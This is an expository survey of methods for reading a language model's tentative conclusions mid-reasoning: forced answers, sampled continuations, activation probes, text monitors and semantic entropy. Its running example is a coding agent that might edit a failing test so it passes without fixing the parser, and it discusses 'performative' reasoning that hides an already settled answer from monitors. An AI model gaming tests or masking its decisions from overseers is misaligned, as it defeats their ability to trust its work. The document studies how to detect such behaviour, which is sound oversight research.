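# Reading out a model's tentative conclusions when there is no fixed answer set

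## What a tentative conclusion is and how it can be measured

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one, usually with some randomness. Many current models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The part of the trace up to some chosen point is a prefix. The result often becomes predictable well before the trace ends. For example, a model diagnosing a patient may have half a page of reasoning left to write, yet reach the same diagnosis almost every time it continues from that point. A readout is any measurement, made at a prefix, of what the model is heading toward.

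An agent is a language model that acts through other software. Instead of answering, it can write a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, such as a file path or a search query. A surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent's prefix therefore contains tool results as well as the model's own words. *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) represents each action as a pair of name and arguments, or as an empty action when the agent only replies to the user.

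We can guess where a model is heading by reading its text or by looking at its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes internally for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from those numbers. The probe in Sarfati's *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written* is a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, that takes 4,096 of these numbers as input. It predicts whether the shell command a coding agent is about to write will change an existing file. Such detectors are usually graded by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. On commands that followed some written reasoning, Sarfati's probe reached 0.994, while matching a fixed list of keywords against the reasoning reached 0.635.

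Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, measures how spread out a probability distribution $p$ is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability. For three equally likely outcomes it is $\log 3$, about 1.1 with natural logarithms.

### Stopping now, carrying on, and looking inside

"What the model is heading toward" can mean the answer it would give if stopped, the outcome it would reach if left alone, or whatever an observer can decode from its activations. It is easy to measure one of these and draw a conclusion about another.

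The forced answer is what the model gives when someone cuts off its reasoning at the prefix and makes it answer at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) spells out the recipe: keep the question and the first $i$ steps of reasoning, append the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, and let the model complete it. Repeating this after every step yields a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning at all. Multiple-choice questions make sampling unnecessary. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, take the model's raw scores $z_k$ for the letters A to D at prefix $k$ and convert them into probabilities:

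$$f_k(a)=\frac{e^{z_k(a)}}{\sum_{b\in\{A,B,C,D\}} e^{z_k(b)}}$$

The eventual-outcome distribution is the share of continuations from the prefix that end in each outcome, a continuation being one sampled completion of the work to its end. For a question $q$ and a prefix $c_{1:k}$, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define it as a sum over everything the model might still write:

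$$p_k(a)=\sum_{c_{>k}} P(c_{>k}\mid q,c_{1:k})\;P(a\mid q,c_{1:k},c_{>k})$$

The first factor is the probability of one particular remaining stretch of reasoning. The second is the probability of answer $a$ given that stretch. There are far too many possible continuations to compute the sum, so researchers sample. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues drew 16 continuations at every sixteenth token and counted how often each answer came up. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, drew 100 at each sentence, and *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had earlier built such distributions from single token positions. Forced answering, which cuts the model off, keeps only the term in which the remaining reasoning is empty and gives that term all the weight.

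A probe $g$ takes the activations $h_{1:k}$ at the prefix and returns its own estimate, $d_k(a)=g_a(h_{1:k})$. The meaning of the estimate depends on the probe's training labels. A probe trained on final answers approximates $p_k$ with little compute, and one trained on forced answers approximates $f_k$. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could tell from a model's activations which tool a request called for, before the model wrote the call. But a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well, so the activations may have reflected the topic of the request rather than a choice of tool. Decodable information also need not drive behaviour. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) could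 read how settled an agent's next move was from one place in the activations. When they pushed the activations there toward a chosen move, the agent made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a push in a random direction.

A model's forced answer can differ from the answer it eventually reaches, even when both are measured correctly. In an invented example, a model must work out how many usable pens there are in 12 boxes of 8 when 5 pens are broken, and the prefix ends just after it has written that 12 times 8 is 96. If forced to answer there, it says 96 with probability 0.7 and 91 with probability 0.3. If allowed to continue, it nearly always subtracts the broken pens, and 95% of continuations end in 91. Bogdan and colleagues raise this as a general limitation of forced answering, because a step may be necessary for the answer yet reliably come late in the trace, and forced answers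 at every earlier prefix will then miss it.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove how the two quantities are tied together. They treat the probability of a correct answer, but the argument covers any outcome. Averaged over what the model may write next, the eventual-outcome probability at the next step equals its present value,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{k+1}(a)\mid q,c_{1:k}\,]=p_k(a),$$

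because $p_k$ already averages over all those possibilities. The forced answer is under no such constraint and can drift in a predictable direction. Since the two must agree once the trace is complete, the gap $p_k(a)-f_k(a)$ is exactly the drift still to be expected. For the answer 91 in the pen example it is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. Zhou and colleagues have an invented case of their own, in which two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correct, but one would be right 75% of the time if stopped now and the other 25%. Stopping helps one trace and hurts the other, and no forecast of the final answer, however accurate, can tell them apart.

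In real models, the gap varies a good deal. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small reasoning model already had the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and sampled four continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, so the two measurements nearly agreed. At 90 of those points, they inserted a sentence asserting a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterward were correct only 32.2% of the time, but 93.6% of continuations still ended with the correct answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared answers forced before any reasoning with the answers the model most often reached by reasoning freely, and the two matched on 67% of forecasting questions.

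Some of the variation comes from how one stops the model. *VERS* (2026) waited until a model had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row, then compared several ways of continuing from the same text. Returning the settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points less than letting the model continue. Closing the reasoning and having the model write out an answer gave 49.4%, so two ways of stopping at the same point differed by about ten points. A likely reason is that the model can keep reasoning while it writes the answer, as some models did in *OS-Pruner* (2026) when they were cut off very early. The phrase used to force an answer is also often off-policy, meaning that the model would be unlikely to write it at that point, and it may influence the answer.

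The commitment point is the earliest prefix of a trace after which a readout's leading outcome no longer changes. Okcu and colleagues define it this way for forced choices among an agent's moves. Different readouts can have different commitment points, since forced answers and eventual outcomes can settle at different places in the trace. One can locate the commitment point only once the trace is complete. While the trace is still being generated, four matching answers in a row can serve as a guess that the model has reached it.

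### A coding agent and a failing test

A user asks a coding agent to get a project's tests passing, and one test fails. The test checks that the project's parser (the code that turns raw text into structured data) skips an empty line in its input, but the parser raises an error instead. The prefix ends after the agent has run the test, opened the test and parser files, and begun to reason about which of them is at fault.

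The agent's continuations from this prefix end in one of three ways. In some, it patches the parser so that empty lines no longer cause an error. In others, it edits the test so that the error counts as the expected result. In the rest, it changes nothing and asks the user which behaviour is intended. If the parser is at fault, editing the test makes it pass without fixing the bug, so a supervisor would want to know early whether the agent is going to do this.

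Forced and eventual outcomes can differ here, as they did with the pens. The agent might make a one-line edit to the test if forced to act at once, even though in most continuations it would have read the documentation and patched the parser.

### What goes missing without an answer list

Researchers often choose multiple choice because it makes measurement easy. Boppana and colleagues used benchmarks with four options so that their probes could classify among letters instead of decoding an exact answer. The agent that Okcu and colleagues studied can only move left, right, up or down. In both cases the denominator of the softmax formula above has four terms. The failing-test agent can write any text, so there is no short list of options to normalise over. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of one exact reply, but that product shrinks as the reply grows, so a forty-line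 patch will almost always look less probable than a one-line question. Writing the three endings into the prompt as options makes it possible to normalise over them, but their probabilities will then add up to one even if the agent was about to do something else.

Exact replies are the wrong unit in any case, because many wordings share one meaning. Suppose a model would write "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "acute MI" with probability 0.2 each, and "pulmonary embolism" with probability 0.3. The likeliest string is the embolism, though the infarction has twice its probability. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the general problem: uncertainty over tokens mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. The remedy is to add up probabilities within a semantic cluster $C$, a group of outputs that mean the same,

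$$P(C\mid x)=\sum_{s\in C}P(s\mid x),$$

and to take the entropy over clusters, the semantic entropy. Somebody then has to decide what means the same. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) admits that sameness of meaning, as one can test it in practice, is not strictly transitive, so that the grouping need not be unique, though its authors found that this caused little trouble. Plans may be less forgiving than short answers. "Make the parser skip empty lines" resembles "make the parser skip empty lines and relax the test", which resembles "relax the test", and the two ends of that chain are the outcomes that the supervisor most wants to keep apart.

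The three endings of the example are known in advance only because the example stipulates them. A real agent might delete the test or pin an older version of a library, which no one would have thought to list. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use a parser that maps every output to a discrete label, with a null label for anything it cannot parse. In an open-ended task, the most interesting behaviour could end up under null. Sampling finds outcomes that nobody listed, but it can miss rare ones. An ending that occurs in 5% of continuations is absent from a batch of 16 about 44% of the time ($0.95^{16}$). A probe that classifies is more limited, since it can only output labels from its training data.

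Actions are harder to score than answers because an action has several parts, and each can be right or wrong. Patching the parser and editing the test may both be calls to the same file-editing tool with different paths and content, so a readout that predicted only the tool's name would not distinguish them. *SPORK* (2026) made a model state its next tool call just after it had produced its first token, then compared this with the call it later made. On GAIA, one of the paper's five benchmarks, the tool name matched 98.3% of the time, but the full set of arguments matched only 7.6% of the time. Scores therefore depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) requires the exact name and every argument to match in its evaluation, but its training reward gives partial credit for overlapping words in the arguments once the name is right.

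An agent that asks the user a question makes no tool call, so a readout that forces it to name a tool cannot detect that choice. Mitra and colleagues found that the model's confidence in a forced tool name separated turns that ended in a call from turns that did not with an AUROC of only 0.643. The AUROC rose to 0.862 when they let the model start either a call or a message and measured the probability of a call.

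Even a correct prediction of a tool call's name and arguments may not reveal what the call will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an agent that runs an ordinary build command, which triggers a script that leaks and corrupts the user's private key. Nothing in the command's text indicates this.

### What a readout should be right about

To grade a readout, researchers need a record of what it was meant to predict. Every log contains the final output, meaning the answer or command the model went on to write, but this is only a single draw from the eventual-outcome distribution. If a readout gives 60% to patching the parser and the agent then asks the user instead, that doesn't show the readout was wrong. Checking the 60% figure requires many continuations from that prefix, or many prefixes with similar readings. For a forced answer, a mismatch with the final output may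 not be an error at all, since the model's answer may have changed with further reasoning.

A stricter method is to record what each command actually did. After each command, Sarfati compared every file in the repository with a snapshot, and counted the command as an overwrite only if a file that had existed at the start was now different or gone. In one episode the agent wrote a script to patch a source file, but its command first switched to the wrong directory. The script crashed without changing any file, so the command was labelled benign. On the next turn the agent ran the same script without the directory change, and that command was labelled an overwrite. The probe's few false alarms were mostly edits that the agent tried and failed to make. Its misses were mostly indirect changes, such as running a generator script that rewrites files. Sarfati concludes that the probe tracks intent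 when intent and outcome differ.

That makes the model's intention seem like the better standard, but no log records it. A text monitor (a second model that reads the reasoning trace and judges what the first will do) can look for a plan the trace may state, but Sarfati's agent left its reasoning empty on about half of its tool calls. Okcu and colleagues use words like "belief" and "preference" only as names for what they measured, without claiming human-like thought, and "intention" should be used with the same care. A workable substitute for intention is to label a command by what it would have done if it had run as written in the right place.

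In the failing-test example, the result depends on which standard is used. Suppose the agent writes a sound patch for the parser but gives the wrong path, so no file changes. Its output is a parser patch, and its intention is too under the substitute just described, but the patch has no effect. Or suppose the agent runs a build command that happens to regenerate the test's expected results, and the test now passes. The output is a routine command, but the effect is an edited test. Someone protecting the files will want a readout graded on effects, while someone worried about agents that rig their own tests will also want failed attempts counted.

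## Measurements with a fixed list of answers

With a multiple-choice question, a researcher can measure a model's leaning as a probability for each option and compare very different readouts on the same scale. Methods for open-ended questions have to meet the same standard.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used forced answers to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer or only justifies one it would have given anyway. One of their questions concerns an invented people, the Huhulians. Of these, 30% own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model must say what share of all Huhulians have at least four, choosing from five lettered options, of which 7.2% is correct. It first reasons to the end. The researchers then go back over its reasoning:

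1. They keep the question and the first few sentences of the reasoning, starting with none, and delete the rest.
2. They ask for the single most likely answer and begin the reply themselves, stopping at an open bracket so that the next token should be a letter.
3. They run the model for one token and read off the probability of each letter.
4. They restore the next sentence and repeat until the reasoning is complete.

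The experiment covered eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 sampled traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model. The traces averaged about four sentences. At each point where they cut the reasoning short, Lanham and colleagues recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it did after its complete reasoning. On three sets of school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The changes did not always improve the answers. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, answers changed more often than on any task except AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one point.

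Current reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering, so there are many more places to cut off their reasoning. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* cuts after every sentence and then supplies opening words that suit the task. These words start a data field if the answer is a letter, an answer box if it is a number, or a tool call if it is a tool's name. The numbers are single tokens and the tools take no arguments, so the answers are easy to compare. Okcu and colleagues force an agent's choice among four moves in much the same way. Search queries have no list of options, so the model writes the whole query. Two queries count as the same answer if a text encoder gives them vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

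Forced answers often change briefly and then change back. In the series C, C, B, C, D, D, D, for example, the lone B probably means little. The paper therefore also computes a smoothed series, which accepts a new answer only once it has appeared $k$ times in a row. With $k=2$, the series above becomes C, C, C, C, C, D, D, which has one change instead of three.

For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks, as the smoothed results for the same model show:

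| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 |
| Numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |
| Search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Choice of tool | 98.8% | 856 |

The model almost never changed its choice of tool, which lowers the 32% figure. It changed its answer on about three quarters of the numerical problems. A stable answer can also be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the smoothed answer never changed in 48.9% of cases, yet accuracy was 5.2%.

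The paper trains a linear probe to recognise from the activations when the last change has happened, and stops the model there to save tokens. On multiple choice, one setting of the probe saved 483 of roughly 1,280 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Stopping at random points saved 513 tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

The option probabilities can also help to predict whether a model's final answer is correct. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, take a finished trace of $T$ steps that ends in answer $\hat a$. They append the words "Final Answer:" after each step $i$ and read the probability $q_i(\hat a)$ that the model gives to the answer it eventually chose. Their best score is a weighted average,

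$$S=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\,q_i(\hat a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{\beta i/T},$$

in which a positive $\beta$ makes later steps count for more. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, this score separated the correct answers of Llama-3-8B from its errors with an AUROC of 0.823. Merely counting the steps at which $\hat a$ was in the lead gave 0.775, so the size of the probabilities carries some information. The entropy of the model's output tokens gave 0.498, no better than guessing. Giving more weight to early steps made the score worse on all four benchmarks. The score has an obvious blind spot, since an error that the model favours from the first step to the last will look like a correct answer.

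### How early answers settle

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, measured how much of a trace a model needs before its forced answer stops changing. They expressed this as a ratio, which is 0.7 if the answer settles at the seventh of ten sentences. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on the larger model's outputs. The distribution of ratios peaked near 0 for NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning, around 0.8 for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 for the harder GPQA-Diamond and AIME.

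Some later papers find a sharper transition. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which covers three model families and four reasoning tasks, the probability of the final answer typically jumped at a single step and barely moved afterwards, even when the model kept hedging and rechecking. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) finds that a model usually has a measurable preference for its eventual answer before a parser can find that answer in the text.

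In other experiments, answers built up slowly. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), forced answers were correct 14% of the time after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the complete reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave one version of a model partial arithmetic traces from another and asked for an immediate answer. In any pairing, at most 18.8% of traces were stably correct halfway through, and at most 44.4% were at the 80% point. The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement, because a model can recall a fact at once but has to work through the digits of a long sum.

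Where the commitment point falls also depends on its definition. *Drop the Act* (2026) places it at the first prefix whose forced answer is correct, whereas *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also requires every later forced answer to be correct. If the forced answers run wrong, right, wrong, right, right, the commitment point is at the second answer under the first definition and at the fourth under the stricter one. Both definitions require an answer key. Tracking only whether the answer changes removes the need for one, and also finds the point at which a model settles on a mistake.

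A run of identical answers early in a trace is weak evidence that the answer has settled. Liu and Wang tried stopping their 32-billion-parameter model once it had given the same forced answer several times in a row. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 38.4% on NaturalQuestions, but fell from 91% to 55% on MATH-500 and from 73.3% to 13.3% on AIME. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) found such runs in 679 of 684 traces, half the time within the first tenth of the trace. These early answers were correct 27.5% of the time, against 85.2% when the model ran to completion. Early stopping worked better when Liu and Wang trained a small network on the model's activations to recognise the last change of answer. This kept accuracy on MATH-500 at 90%, but saved only 17% of the tokens, compared with 75% when stopping after repeated answers.

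### Activations, forced answers and text at the same prefix

Boppana and colleagues compared three readouts on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Each readout had to predict the model's final answer letter, whether or not it was correct.

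The first readout was an attention probe. An ordinary linear probe looks at one token's activations, but the relevant information may sit at a few scattered tokens in a long trace. An attention probe learns which tokens to look at. It gives each token $j$ up to the prefix $k$ a weight $\alpha_j$ and pools the activations,

$$\bar h_k=\sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j h_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le k}\alpha_j=1,$$

before assigning probabilities to the four letters. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, it predicted the final letter with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe managed 31.9%, close to chance. An attention probe trained on randomly shuffled labels reached only 28.2%, which suggests that the real probe was reading information already in the activations and not solving the questions itself.

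The second readout was the forced answer. The third was a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the question and the reasoning up to the prefix. It was instructed not to solve the question, and to reply "N/A" unless the text showed a leaning toward one option.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began at low accuracy and improved at similar rates. To compare the rates of improvement, Boppana and colleagues fitted smooth curves to accuracy over the trace, divided the trace into twentieths, and averaged the absolute difference between the slopes of the curves. A value near zero means that the monitor's accuracy from the text improved about as fast as the other readout's accuracy.

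| Model and readout compared with the monitor | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

They call the reasoning "performative" where the gap is large, because the model keeps writing as if undecided when its answer is already predictable. In one example, a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave over 90% to one option before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. On a question about Python, the model first favored the answer that would be correct in Python 2. At the 38th step it took into account that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's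 reading switched.

The contrast between the two benchmarks is very strong for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS. Forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern, so the probes probably don't explain it. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining, where their accuracy dropped to 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. A stronger objection is that the monitor was instructed to be cautious. A less cautious monitor might have named the answer sooner from the same text, which would have narrowed the gap. The measure also compares slopes, not levels, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin would score zero.

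Some of the reasoning does track real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. Turning points, such as "wait" followed by a correction, occurred at a rate of 0.020 per step in these traces and 0.045 in the others. Within a single trace, however, turning points followed jumps in the probe's reading for one model and preceded them for the other, and the pattern varied with the benchmark and the window size.

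The probe can also be used to stop the model early, with the probe's prediction taken as the answer. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at similar accuracy. The trade-off depends on how confident the probe must be before the model stops. With a 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it also kept 97% of its performance and used half as many tokens.

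### Sampling endings instead of forcing an answer

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues follow the sampled eventual-outcome distribution $p_k$ along the trace and call the sequence $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_K$ an answer-distribution trajectory. They sampled trajectories from sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks. Only the science benchmark ARC lists its answer options. The other three are sets of mathematics problems, where the parser reduces each ending to a normalised answer and the list of outcomes grows as new answers appear in the samples.

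They describe a trajectory with four kinds of measure:

- The effective number of answers is $e^{H(p_k)}$, the exponential of the entropy. It equals 1 when one answer has all the probability and 2 when two answers are equally likely.
- The number of switches counts how often the leading answer changes.
- Movement between neighbouring prefixes is $\tfrac12\sum_a|p_{k+1}(a)-p_k(a)|$, the amount of probability that has shifted from some answers to others. Adding this up gives the total for the trace.
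- Commitment is the earliest prefix from which one answer stays at or above a threshold, usually 0.8, until the end.

The failing-test example can show why entropy alone is not enough. Suppose someone asks the agent whether the parser or the test is at fault, and samples continuations at three prefixes of two traces.

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "parser" | 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 |
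| Probability of "test" | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Entropy | 0.33, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67, 0.33 |
| Effective number of answers | 1.38, 1.96, 1.38 | 1.38, 1.96, 1.38 |
| Switches | 0 | 1 |
| Total movement | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Answer committed to | parser | test |

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which answer each belongs to. Someone watching only the entropy would see uncertainty rise and fall in the same way in both traces, and would miss that the second ended with the conclusion that the test was at fault. Semantic entropy has the same limitation because it applies the same formula to clusters of meaning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that, in real traces, two models could have similar entropy curves on the same question but differ in which answer led and in whether the correct answer was ahead.

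Knowing which answer is leading also helps to explain errors. Wrong traces in which the correct answer never led need a different remedy from those in which it led at first and then lost out. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these cases. Commitment time varied even more between individual traces than between models. As a fraction of the trace, its standard deviation was 0.32 among traces from the same model on the same task, and 0.16 between the averages of different models.

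The most accurate quarter of model–task pairs had fewer effective answers and fewer switches than average, and committed earlier. The quarter with the shortest reasoning had more of both and committed later. This may have little to do with brevity, because the pairs with the shortest reasoning were correct only 18.6% of the time, against 78.8% for the most accurate pairs.

These measurements take a lot of compute because they rely on sampling. A 600-token trace with a checkpoint every 16 tokens has 39 prefixes, so sampling 16 continuations from each requires 624 continuations. The number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. Estimates from 16 samples are also noisy. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5 at two neighbouring prefixes, the estimates for either answer will still differ by about 0.14 on average between those prefixes, and the answer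 that appears more likely will often change. Some of the measured switches and movement must therefore be sampling noise.

### Forced answers beside full continuations

Forced answers take much less compute than continuations, so it would be convenient to use them instead. Zhou and colleagues give the most direct evidence on when this works. They found a small average loss when a model continued past a correct forced answer, and the loss was concentrated at a few prefixes. At 348 of the 379 prefixes they tested, all four sampled continuations kept the correct answer. At the 12 prefixes whose original trace had ended wrong, new continuations kept it only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the rest. The forced answer therefore predicted the final answer very well at most prefixes but poorly at a few, and because it was correct at all of them, it could not be used to identify those few.

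Forced and freely reasoned answers agree less often on forecasting questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, they matched on 67% of questions in the main test and 56% in a set from early 2026. Yet free reasoning was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate on the main test. Similar accuracy therefore does not show that two readouts agree.

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) deals with the difference by training probes with several labels for each prefix. One label records whether the forced answer is correct, and another records whether it matches the answer the model reached when it finished naturally. Two more record whether that natural answer was correct and whether any later answer was correct. If the forced answer is correct but the model finishes with a wrong one, the first label is positive and the second is negative.

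Curves of forced-answer accuracy can mislead even when each reading is sound. Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens generated, averaging over the traces still running. Traces on easy questions tend to finish early, so the remaining traces are increasingly those on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in the answers. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on the traces that kept going rose by 8.5 points over that range, but the traces that finished were disproportionately correct, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. Plotting accuracy against the fraction of each trace completed, as Boppana and colleagues do, keeps every trace in the average at every point.

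### What a fixed list makes checkable, and what it distorts

A shared list of answers makes disagreements between readouts easy to interpret. If the probe gives B and the forced answer is C, the readouts differ in the answer itself, not its wording. The log also records the letter the model finally chose, so researchers can grade every prefix of a trace against it without hiring judges.

They can then test calibration, which asks whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If $r_k(a)$ is the probability that a readout gives to answer $a$ at prefix $k$, and $Y$ is the final answer, a calibrated readout satisfies

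$$P\big(Y=a \mid r_k(a)=v\big)=v .$$

A probe is well calibrated if the answers it gives 80% probability turn out to be the model's final answer 80% of the time. Boppana and colleagues found that their DeepSeek-R1 probes were well calibrated on both benchmarks. Their GPT-OSS probes were well calibrated on MMLU-Redux but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, so a probe's calibration may not carry over to a new kind of question.

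Some open tasks allow part of this checking. *Drop the Act* forces a model to write a program mid-reasoning and runs it against test cases. The tests show whether the program works, but not whether the model would have written the same program later.

The main weakness of forced answering is that the cut is off-policy. When Zhou and colleagues truncated 160 traces without adding a phrase to force an answer, the model gave no answer in 69% of them. When it did answer unprompted, its answer and the forced one were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* compared two wordings of the phrase at each of 46,360 prefixes. Overall, the rates of correct answers differed by only 0.9 percentage points, but early in a trace the wording affected which answer the model gave. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both wordings should have produced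 that same answer.

An abrupt cut can also interrupt a model in the middle of a calculation. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers from two mid-sized distilled models became less accurate in the second half of the trace. They suggest that the models may have relied too heavily on whatever they were computing at that moment, as in the pen example.

The list of options can itself distort the measurement. Boppana and colleagues left the smaller distilled models out of their GPQA-Diamond comparison because, when the questions were too hard for them, those models tended to pick particular letters regardless of what was asked. A readout can predict such a letter early without revealing anything about the model's reasoning.

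A model may also choose an option that differs from the answer it worked out. In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the reasoning about the Huhulians, changing 24% to 20%. The model then correctly calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues note that models in this position often pick the nearest option, although here 7.2% was slightly nearer. Measuring the probability of each of the five letters would have shown the model's preference for 4.67% but not the 6% it had calculated.

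## Sampling continuations and grouping them by meaning

Without a list of possible answers, a researcher can sample many continuations from the same prefix and then group them by meaning, so the categories come from what the model wrote.

### The procedure

1. Choose a prefix and sample $N$ continuations from it, using the model's normal settings. An agent needs a fresh copy of its files each time, or the first continuation will change the project for all the others.
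2. Extract the part to compare, such as a diagnosis, a final patch, or the first command that changes a file.
3. Start a cluster with the first output. Compare each later output with one member of every existing cluster, then add it to the cluster it matches or start a new one.
4. Count the outputs. If $n_C$ of them fall in cluster $C$, its estimated probability is $\hat p(C)=n_C/N$.
5. Repeat at later prefixes, keeping the same clusters so that the counts stay comparable.

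Three common ways to decide whether two outputs match are to test whether each entails the other, to measure the similarity of their embeddings (the vectors a text encoder assigns them), or to have a second language model sort them into categories. The entropy of the groups' estimated probabilities then measures how widely the outputs are spread across the groups.

Suppose that, of 20 continuations of the failing-test agent, 11 patch the parser, 6 edit the test and 3 ask the user a question. The entropy is 0.97, which corresponds to about 2.7 effective outcomes. A coarser comparison might put both kinds of file edit into one cluster, "changes a file so that the test passes". The counts become 17 and 3, and the effective number of outcomes drops to about 1.5. The agent now looks nearly decided, but only because the grouping no longer separates patching the parser from editing the test, the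 choice that matters most to its supervisor.

### From finished answers to unfinished reasoning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) to spot unreliable answers to factual questions. They sampled several complete answers to each question and grouped answers that entailed each other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. A small language-inference model judged entailment from each answer together with its question, because "Paris" alone is not a claim. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over wordings but only 0.33 over meanings. When the researchers labelled 300 outputs by hand, the automatic judgements were 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

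Two continuations should share a cluster only if each entails the other. "The agent edited the parser and the test" entails "the agent edited the parser", so a one-way check could group them and lose the distinction between an agent that tampered with the test and one that did not.

The original method added up the probabilities of the sampled wordings. A version that Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published in *Nature* in 2024 can instead use counts alone, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* explains. This version therefore also works on models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities.

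These methods compare finished answers to a question. To apply them to unfinished reasoning, one adds the reasoning so far to the question and samples continuations. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) estimates entropy this way from 16 continuations per prefix, and describes the estimate as biased in small samples but good enough for comparing trends. The bias can still distort a trend, because it depends on the number of possible outcomes. If there are $K$ possible outcomes and none is very rare, an estimate from $N$ samples is too low by roughly $(K-1)/2N$. With 16 samples, that is about 0.25 for nine outcomes and 0.03 for two. If many outcomes are open early in a trace and few remain later, the measured entropy will fall less than the true entropy does.

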